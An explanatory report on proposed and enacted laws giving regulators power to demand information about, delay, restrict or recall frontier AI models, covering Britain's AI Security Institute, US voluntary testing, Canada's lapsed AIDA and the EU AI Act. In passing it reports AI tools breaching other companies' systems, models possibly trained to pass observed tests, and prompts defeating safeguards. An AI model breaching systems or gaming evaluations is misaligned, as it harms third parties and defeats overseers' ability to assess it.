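# Statutory regulators for AI safety: powers to compel, delay or prohibit the release of AI models in proposed laws

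## What a regulator needs in order to stop a model release

A statutory regulator is a public body or office-holder whose powers over companies come from legislation and don't depend on the companies' consent. Airlines, drug makers, banks and power generators have worked under such regulators for decades, and many need permission before they can start operating. Since 2022, lawmakers and governments in Canada, the European Union, China, the United States and the United Kingdom have drafted rules that would give regulators similar authority over developers of the most advanced AI, with powers to demand information about a model, delay its release or order it off the market. Most of these texts were still bills, drafts or recommendations in December 2026. Unlike most products covered by older laws, an AI model is a computer file, so a regulator can withdraw it only while someone controls all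 the copies.

### Frontier models and the ways of releasing them

The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, these models can write, program and answer questions in many fields, whereas earlier systems did one job. Because the standard for "most capable" keeps rising, legislators have looked for a measure that a company can check against its own records. They usually choose computing power, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

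*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It used computing power as a stand-in for that danger and suggested 10²⁶ operations as one possible threshold. A developer knows the number of operations before training starts, applying the threshold takes little judgement, and a company that can pay for so much computing can probably pay for compliance too. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, so a dangerous model may fall below a threshold that would once have caught it. A developer could also publish a model trained to just below the threshold and leave someone else to train it further.

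Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The effect of a stop order depends on what the developer does with those weights.

Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then watch how people use the model, tighten its safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether, so it can comply with an order to stop by switching the model off. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep the legal and technical ability to do this at short notice. They also warned that suddenly withdrawing a model is itself a hazard if customers have built services that cannot safely lose it overnight, and the warning applies equally to regulators.

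A power to stop the release of an open-weight model has its full effect only before the developer publishes the weights. After that, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, alter and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Even a limited release can lead to uncontrolled copying. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. An order served on Meta at that point could have done little beyond stopping Meta's own distribution.

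Open models also limit what an authority gains by holding back a closed one. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. An order against a single closed model might therefore delay the spread of a given hacking ability by only some months, unless the authority also had power over the publishers of open weights.

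Developers also use models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. A law that applies only to placing a model on the market does not cover this internal use. Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons why this matters: staff and contractors work with a model while it is still being tested, a company may use it to develop intellectual property that it then sells in another form, and thieves can steal the weights before release.

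### Testing by consent

The best-known public bodies that examine frontier models in Britain and the United States have no power to stop a model's release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). They test models for dangerous capabilities before release and have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator". If its testers think a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it.

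That goodwill lapsed for a time in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI had no right of access that it could invoke against the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and linked it to models that both companies had launched on 22 September. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration dropped the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. By 12 October Narayan could tell Parliament that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

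Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and reported that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. Testing there is voluntary too. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order did not give officials authority to approve or block a launch,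 according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration settled the details of its tests in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not published them.

Even a request from a government may well hold back a model. In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use new frontier models. It had already asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A developer can refuse such a request without breaking the law. If it complies, it has no published test to meet, no date when the restriction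 ends and no decision to challenge in court.

### The case for binding powers and the case against

*Frontier AI Regulation* is the fullest early argument that a regulator could not rely on developers' consent. It appeared in July 2023 with 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. It starts from three features of frontier models. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to test them all, and users keep finding new abilities after release by training the model further or connecting it to other software. Second, safeguards are unreliable because users keep finding prompts that defeat them. Third, capabilities spread because running a model costs far less than training one, and rivals tend to reproduce a new result within a year or two.

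Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulators have to start with the developer, before release, because an authority that watches hospitals or banks will miss a criminal who downloads a model at home, and a fine after a catastrophe comes too late. They proposed safety standards, duties to disclose information to government, and enforcement through either a supervisory authority that could punish violations or a licence to deploy. They also considered a licence to develop, which they compared to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States before testing. But they reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be too burdensome for the risks of 2023 models.

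Much of the case for licensing was a forecast, since its proponents thought no model of the time had the capabilities they feared. Events have since borne out part of it. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. This is good evidence that developers do not fully control their models, but weaker evidence for harm on the scale that would justify requiring a licence.

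The main argument against binding powers is that regulators know too little to use them well. Developers understand their models better than any official does, and the methods for judging danger are immature. An authority that must approve a model under those conditions will either rely on the company's own account or delay the release to be safe. Delaying a useful model also delays its benefits. Narayan told Parliament that two government pilots with frontier AI had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories. A regulator that holds back the next such model for fear of hackers also keeps it from people who would use it to fix vulnerabilities.

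Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of this. They warned that a lack of expertise invites regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They also warned that early rules may lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that compliance costs could fall on safety research, and that licences might entrench the largest companies. A government could also abuse the power for narrow political ends.

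The strength of the objection that regulators know too little depends on their staffing and on the power in question. AISI has shown that a government can recruit specialists for less than private-sector pay, but the American center's recent history suggests how easily such a body can decline. An official also needs less certainty to demand a test report than to forbid a launch, and demanding the report is one way to acquire the missing knowledge.

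### The ladder of powers

Legislators can choose among seven kinds of power and often combine several.

| Power | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information power | The authority demands documents, answers, reports or access to a model. | It delays nothing by itself. |
| Compelled testing | The developer must let the authority or an outside assessor test the model. | A bad result stops nothing unless another power backs it. |
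| Waiting period | The developer gives notice or access a fixed number of days before release. | The developer may release when the days run out. |
| Pre-release approval | The developer may not release until the authority has said yes; a licence is one form. | A slow authority blocks safe models too. |
| Standing prohibition | The law itself forbids release above a stated level of risk, without any prior decision by an authority. | The developer makes the first judgement of its own model. |
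| Emergency order | The authority suspends or restricts a model for a limited time because of an urgent danger. | Someone must detect the danger in time. |
| Recall | The authority orders the developer to withdraw a model already on the market. | Nobody can retrieve published weights. |

The lower rows depend on the upper ones. Anderljung and colleagues observed that every enforcement measure depends on adequate information, which they said might come from document requests, site inspections, audits and compulsory reports of serious accidents. This information also needs protection, because a file explaining how a model could help build a weapon would be a target for theft.

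Waiting periods and pre-release approval both delay a release. If the authority does nothing, the developer can release the model once a waiting period ends, but under an approval rule it must keep waiting. The 30-day waiting period in President Trump's order is voluntary.

### Six questions to ask of any design

Two laws that seem to grant the same power can work quite differently, depending on who decides, what triggers the decision, what burden of proof applies, how long the restriction lasts, what the penalties are, and what appeal is available.

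The decision to stop a release may lie with a minister, a specialist agency or a court, and some draft laws give part of it to private assessors. A regulator has operational independence if it decides individual cases without instruction from a minister or president. Under ministerial control, a minister can make, direct, delegate or withdraw those decisions. In the United States, a cabinet secretary or the president has this role.

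A trigger is the fact that allows a regulator to use a power. A computing threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities fits the law's purpose better, but somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. An incident is the most certain trigger, but some of the harm has already happened by then.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues sorted models into four classes, including one for models in which testers had found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain. Such a model could be released if the authority had to show that it was dangerous, but not if the developer had to show that it was safe. They suggested a middle course for this class, limiting who may receive the weights and monitoring the model closely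 for a period such as 12 months.

The longer an order lasts, the more it costs the company and the more the authority can learn. A few weeks may be enough to run a round of tests and repair the safeguards, but even a delay that short can be expensive in a market where Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the same day in September 2026.

Penalties range from public naming through fines to exclusion from the market, and US securities regulators can bar individuals from serving as directors of listed companies. If a fine is small compared with the revenue from a launch, a company can pay it and release the model anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the firms behind most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the jurisdiction of a country such as Britain. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a country's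 rules should apply to the models people there can use, wherever the developer is based, since companies will want to keep those customers.

An appeal lets a court or tribunal correct a regulator that has misjudged a model. Its effect depends on the grounds the law allows, how quickly the judges rule and, most of all, whether the regulator's order stays in force during the appeal. If a court lifts the order before ruling and the developer publishes the model's weights, the regulator can no longer prevent the release, even if it wins the appeal.

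## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: a minister who could order systems off the market

Canada's government was among the first to propose letting a minister order an AI system off the market. In June 2022 it introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, in the House of Commons. The first two parts of the bill concerned privacy, and Part 3 would have enacted the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it lapsed without becoming law. AIDA is a nearly pure example of ministerial control, because one member of the cabinet could have demanded records, ordered audits and decided whether a system had to stop.

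### High-impact systems

AIDA covered companies that traded in AI systems across provincial or national borders. It exempted federal institutions and any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the security intelligence service and the signals intelligence agency. Its heaviest duties applied to "high-impact systems". According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, anyone who designed, developed or offered such a system had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether the safeguards worked, and keep records. If use of the system caused "material harm", or was likely to, the person responsible had to tell the minister as soon as feasible.

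The bill left the cabinet to define "high-impact system" and "material harm" later, in regulations. Its definition of "harm" covered only individual people: injury to their bodies or minds, damage to their property, and financial loss. A cyberattack on a power company would therefore have counted as harm only through its effects on individuals.

The government explained its intentions in a March 2023 companion document, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy texts, as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. It was interested in software for screening applicants for jobs or credit, biometric identification, content recommendation, and safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Ministers had introduced C-27 five months before ChatGPT appeared. The minister would have had the power to stop a frontier model only if the cabinet had written regulations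 broad enough to include it.

The government reasoned that a model alone is not a complete AI system, so a researcher who published an open model for others to build on would have no duties under the Act. Duties would begin with the company that turned the model into a working high-impact system. For an open-weight frontier model, that is too late to prevent release, because the weights are already public by then.

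### The minister's orders

The powers belonged to the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry and roughly followed the steps of an investigation. Under section 13, the minister could demand a company's general records at any time, including its reasons for deciding whether a system was high-impact. To get more detailed records under section 14, the minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that using the system could result in harm or biased output. Canadian courts place "reasonable grounds to believe" above suspicion but below the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases.

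Section 15 let the minister order a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached its duties or ignored a demand for records. The company paid either way and had to hand over the report. But the minister had no power to send officials into the company or have them test the system, so the government would have relied mainly on the developer's paperwork and an auditor's report to assess a model.

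After an audit, section 16 let the minister order the company to take any specified measure to address anything in the report, even if the measure did not correct a breach of the Act.

Section 17 let the minister order anyone responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could issue the order without a prior audit, even to a developer that had followed every rule. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets the full original Act beside the government's later changes. The original section 17 had no time limit and did not expressly require the minister to hear the company before acting. It also exempted the order from rules in the Statutory Instruments Act on examining and registering regulations,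 which could otherwise have delayed it.

The wording of section 17 suits a system already in use. The Act did not require developers to notify the minister before a launch or wait for a response, so the minister might have learned of a new model on the same day as the public. Section 17 also required that the harm be imminent. If testers found that a model could help a competent amateur make a pathogen, the risk would be grave, but the minister might struggle to show that harm was imminent before anyone had tried to make one.

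Section 18 allowed the minister to order a company to publish information about its compliance, though not confidential business information. The minister could also publish information directly to expose a breach, or when a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm and publication was essential to prevent that harm.

### Enforcement through the Federal Court

Anyone who received an order would have had to obey it. If a company refused, the minister could have filed a certified copy in the Federal Court, giving it the force of a court order. No judge would have had to examine the minister's reasons first. A company that still refused would have risked proceedings for contempt of court.

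AIDA provided no appeal against these orders. The same bill would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions, but it would have had no jurisdiction over AI. A developer would have had to seek judicial review, the general procedure for challenging federal decisions. In judicial review, judges consider whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, and do not normally make a new decision themselves. The order would have stayed in force during the review unless the court suspended it, so a mistaken order could have kept a harmless product off the market for months.

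The bill set out two groups of offences, with maximum penalties in Canadian dollars. Prosecutors could choose to proceed by indictment, which is used for serious cases, or by the simpler summary procedure.

| Offence and procedure | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the Act's duties, obstruction or misleading information, on indictment | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | A fine at the court's discretion |
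| The same, on summary conviction | $5 million or 2% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $50,000 |
| General offences, on indictment | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | A fine at the court's discretion, five years less a day in prison, or both |
| General offences, on summary conviction | $20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $100,000, two years less a day in prison, or both |

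A company could defend itself against the charges in the first two rows by showing it had exercised due diligence. The general offences covered using unlawfully obtained personal information to build or run an AI system, and releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. They also covered releasing a system while knowing, or being reckless as to whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, but only if that harm then occurred.

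Disobeying a stop order was not one of these offences. A prosecutor might have argued that it was obstruction, but contempt of court was the surer way to punish it. The cabinet could also have created administrative penalties, which a regulator imposes without a trial. The bill set no amounts for them, and the government planned to wait until the industry had adjusted to the new rules before introducing them.

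Under the companion document, the minister could refer a case to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada but had no say in whether the service prosecuted.

### A Commissioner inside the industry ministry

Section 33 allowed, but did not require, the minister to designate a senior official of the department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to assist the minister. The Commissioner had only the powers that the minister chose to delegate, which could include any power under this part of the Act except making regulations.

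Blakes, a Canadian law firm, contrasted the AI Commissioner's post with that of the Privacy Commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament. Under C-27, members of the new privacy tribunal would also have been more independent than the AI Commissioner. They would have held office for terms of up to five years, and the cabinet could have removed them only for cause. The bill gave the AI Commissioner no fixed term and no protection against removal.

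Critics objected that the same minister would promote the AI industry and police it. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, reported in a letter to the Commons industry committee on 28 November 2023 that many stakeholders thought the bill gave the minister too many powers and the Commissioner no clear role. He acknowledged that some also saw a conflict of interest between enforcement and his department's economic priorities. The campaign group OpenMedia reported that the Assembly of First Nations also objected to the lack of an independent Commissioner and called the exemption for defence and intelligence bodies "chilling".

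The worry was reasonable. According to the companion document, the federal government had allocated $568 million to AI research, skills and industry standards, and one stated aim of AIDA was to "prominently position Canadian firms and values in global AI development". A minister with that aim might hesitate to halt the product of a company that was about to open a laboratory in Toronto or Montreal. The greater danger was therefore that the minister would have reasons not to use the power at all, rather than that the minister would stop too many systems.

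The government said it had chosen this arrangement deliberately. It argued that AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so enforcement decisions would affect policy, and the two functions had to work closely together under the minister's direction in the early years. In its view, a statutory Commissioner would still separate the regulatory work from the department's other activities and build up expertise. This is a reasonable argument for keeping rule-writers and inspectors in close contact, but they could have stayed in contact without reporting to the same minister. The bill also contained no date or procedure for making the Commissioner independent after the early years.

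### The 2023 amendments

Champagne told the committee in September 2023 that the government would consider changes, and sent an outline in early October. Tech Newsday reported that Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called it "frustrating" that the committee and its witnesses would have only an outline to work from. Imran Ahmad, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, thought the proposed changes improved the bill and were needed to win wider support from business. The full text of the AI amendments arrived with the letter of 28 November, more than 17 months after the bill was introduced.

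The amendments moved most investigative powers to the Commissioner and left the orders to change or stop a system with the minister.

| Power | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding documents | Minister: general records at any time, detailed records where harm or bias is possible | Commissioner: the company's written accountability framework, and its assessment of which legal category its system falls into |
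| Audit | Minister: orders the company to audit itself or hire an auditor after a suspected breach | Commissioner: may also carry out the audit, and may act on a likely future breach |
| Corrective measures | Minister: to address anything in an audit report | Minister: to bring an audited company into compliance or remedy a breach |
| Stopping a system for breach | None | Minister: after an audit, if compliance or a remedy is impossible |
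| Stopping a system for danger | Minister: high-impact systems that pose a serious risk of imminent harm | Minister: high-impact or general-purpose systems that pose a risk of imminent and serious harm |

To carry out an audit, the Commissioner could enter business premises, copy data, access computer systems and test a model. The minister could request an audit, but the Commissioner had to refuse and give written reasons if the legal grounds were missing. This gave the Commissioner some influence, because the minister could order corrective measures, or order a system stopped for a breach, only after an audit. The minister did not need an audit to order a dangerous system stopped.

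The new wording of that order also matters for frontier models. The original text required the risk to be serious, whereas the amendment required the harm to be serious, which would better fit a small chance of very grave harm. Both versions required imminence.

Champagne wrote that the Commissioner would remain within the department but carry out key functions independently. The text only partly supports this. The minister would still choose the Commissioner from among the department's senior officials, and could leave the post empty, in which case a new clause gave the Commissioner's powers to the minister. The Commissioner could only investigate, recommend corrections and publish an annual report, so a model that an audit showed to be dangerous would stay on sale unless the minister acted.

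### General-purpose systems

The amendments also explicitly covered general-purpose systems, defined as systems designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes. Most frontier models offered through an app would fit this definition. Before first making such a system available, a developer would have had to assess the harm that could result from any reasonably foreseeable use, put safeguards in place and test whether they worked. It would also have had to build in features for human oversight and use its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise AI-generated content. A qualified third party would then have had to assess whether the developer had met these conditions.

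Developers would not have had to send that assessment to the Commissioner before launch or wait for a reply, so the conditions resembled compelled testing more than pre-release approval. If a developer changed the system so that it created different risks or its safeguards became less effective, the Act would have treated it as a new system and the conditions would have applied again.

The operator of a general-purpose system had to investigate whenever it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards were failing to reduce the risk of such harm. If the suspicion proved correct, the operator had to report to the Commissioner and shut the system down until it had better safeguards. It had to notify the Commissioner when it restarted the system, but did not need permission. This duty could have stopped a system faster than any ministerial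 order, but it relied on a company to judge its own product when the company had the most to lose by stopping.

The bill still had two gaps. The government said companies would not have to show compliance during research and development, so a powerful model still under development could have escaped the rules. The stop orders applied to AI "systems", while the amendments defined a machine learning model separately, so someone who published only a model's weights could have argued that there was no system to withdraw.

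### Rules left for later

The other main complaint was that AIDA left key definitions and requirements to regulations that nobody had drafted. The law firm McMillan noted that critics in parliamentary debate thought the bill lacked substance for this reason. Sookman (2023), a lawyer, described unease among members of Parliament and the public that it was "nothing but a shell of a bill". He thought the companion document did not answer the fundamental criticisms.

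The government replied that it needed room to adapt as the technology changed, and promised to consult before writing the rules. It planned six months of consultation, a year of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three more months before the first regulations took effect. On that timetable AIDA would have come into force at least two years after Parliament passed it.

The government's amendments went further and listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. The cabinet could add or remove classes after considering factors such as the severity of the possible harm. The list answered much of the complaint for makers of hiring software. Developers of general-purpose systems gained less, because eight of the nine conditions for a first release still depended at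 least partly on future regulations. The bill would have required them to assess and reduce risks, but it didn't specify how much risk was too much.

### The end of the bill and later proposals

openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks Canadian legislation, gives the bill's last status as in committee since 24 April 2023. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session and with it every unfinished government bill. The Commons never voted to reject AIDA. But the dispute over who should enforce it and the late arrival of the amendments had used up time that the bill turned out not to have.

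Canada has since taken up parts of the same agenda separately. Bill C-36 succeeds C-27's privacy provisions and is at second reading in the Commons, according to the Parliament of Canada. Its title, unlike that of C-27, mentions no AI statute. The national AI strategy of 2026 promised $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" for trustworthy products, according to MLT Aikins' *Canada’s new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report*. Neither measure by itself allows anyone to stop a release.

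A new regulator may have stronger powers. In September 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, affirmed that Canada would have a technology super-regulator (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). The government is also pursuing Bill C-34, on digital safety, which includes a ban on social media for children. Another minister, Marc Miller, said the government was working on the bill as quickly as possible, but he gave no date for the regulator (Global News, *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*). It is unclear whether the regulator could delay a frontier model's release or order its withdrawal.

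The government has mainly sought to address frontier risks through international cooperation. Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Canada later joined an international declaration on AI safety, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* questioned what it could achieve. Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney have also pressed other governments to create a "global technology stability board", which Solomon has said is urgently needed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*.

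## The EU AI Act: the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can impose a fine. China, California and New York have also enacted AI rules, but only the EU's rules list withdrawal and recall of a general-purpose model as sanctions.

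The Act does not require pre-release approval or a waiting period for these models, so a developer may launch a frontier model before the Commission has examined it.

### How the powers entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their use, with strict duties for software in fields such as recruitment and policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament set out to add some. Its negotiating position of June 2023 placed duties on the developers of "foundation models", as general-purpose models were often called then. It also proposed an AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality, although national authorities would still have handled most enforcement.

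National governments, which negotiate through the Council, disagreed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. France and Germany feared that binding rules would hold back promising domestic developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023. They kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models, and they let developers use codes of practice as one way to show that they complied. They also made the Commission the sole supervisor of general-purpose models, so it needed its own powers to investigate and punish. Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 set out these powers.

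### Classification and notification

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

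Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. The Commission can change this threshold and can also designate models below it, based on criteria such as their abilities, their size and the number of businesses that use them.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission may receive this notice well before the model is ready. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the classification stands unless the Commission accepts the argument. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof over which rules apply, though it does not have to prove that the model is safe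 before releasing it.

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Alerts, documents and tests

An investigation can start with a warning from outside the Commission. The Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send a "qualified alert" under Article 90 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple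 majority of members must approve an alert. One third of them can instead authorise the panel to ask the Commission to seek information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. An alert does not oblige the Commission to investigate either.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation in which the developer can explain itself.

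If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel. In both cases the Commission must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the board's agreement.

The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Its testers may receive every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer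 to switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot study the tests and train its model to pass them.

The Commission may hire outside experts for this work. Before appointing one, it has to consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with AI developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing. Canada's original bill gave the minister no comparable power.

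### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

*Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a developer to comply with the basic duties on general-purpose models. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

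The Article sets an evidential test for requesting safeguards but none for a recall, which is the more severe measure. EU law reduces the effect of this difference by requiring every measure to be proportionate. A court would expect the Commission to show that safeguards or a partial restriction would not have been enough, which would be hard without an evaluation. The Article also sets no maximum duration for a restriction and no date for reviewing it.

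A "request" under Article 93 works as an order in practice, because a developer that ignores it risks a fine. But officials cannot disconnect a model themselves.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may again open a structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Both sides have reason to prefer this, because the developer keeps its product on sale and the Commission gets a faster result than in a contested case.

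The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and Article 93 uses the same terms for models. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from new customers, and recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it for them. The developer of a closed model can do both by cutting off access from the EU, but a developer cannot recall weights that are already public.

The Act does not require any of these steps to happen before a model is released, and it sets the Commission no deadline for them. Most of the developers concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to sending the AI Office a report on a model's risks, normally by the time they release the model. The public will therefore usually be able to use a model before an official finds a serious problem in its report.

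The implementing regulation partly fills this gap. It allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find prima facie (on first appearances) that the developer has infringed the Act. Danger alone does not justify interim measures, although a developer that releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards has probably broken Article 55.

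This is the closest the EU has come to an emergency order, but its legal basis is uncertain and no court has ruled on it. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and the Act does not provide for interim measures against general-purpose models. A developer could argue that the Commission took a power that Parliament and the Council had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how it may do so urgently.

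### Fines and appeals

The Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

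Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, but each investigative step restarts this period, up to a general limit of ten years.

A developer also has a right to be heard before the Commission takes other measures against it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the recital that takes these rights from the EU's general law on product safety checks. Under that law, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to comment before it acts, but if the matter is too urgent, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

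The General Court, the lower court within the Court of Justice of the European Union, hears appeals first. Its judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When they review a restriction or recall, they examine only whether the decision was lawful, and they tend to defer somewhat to the Commission on complex technical questions.

Under the EU treaties, an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision. A developer can ask the court for a suspension, but it must show an arguable case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. EU judges seldom treat lost revenue alone as irreparable, so a restriction would probably stay in force throughout the case, which might last years.

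### Stronger powers over AI systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, including the chatbots through which most people use frontier models. The AI Office now has several powers over these systems that it lacks over the underlying models.

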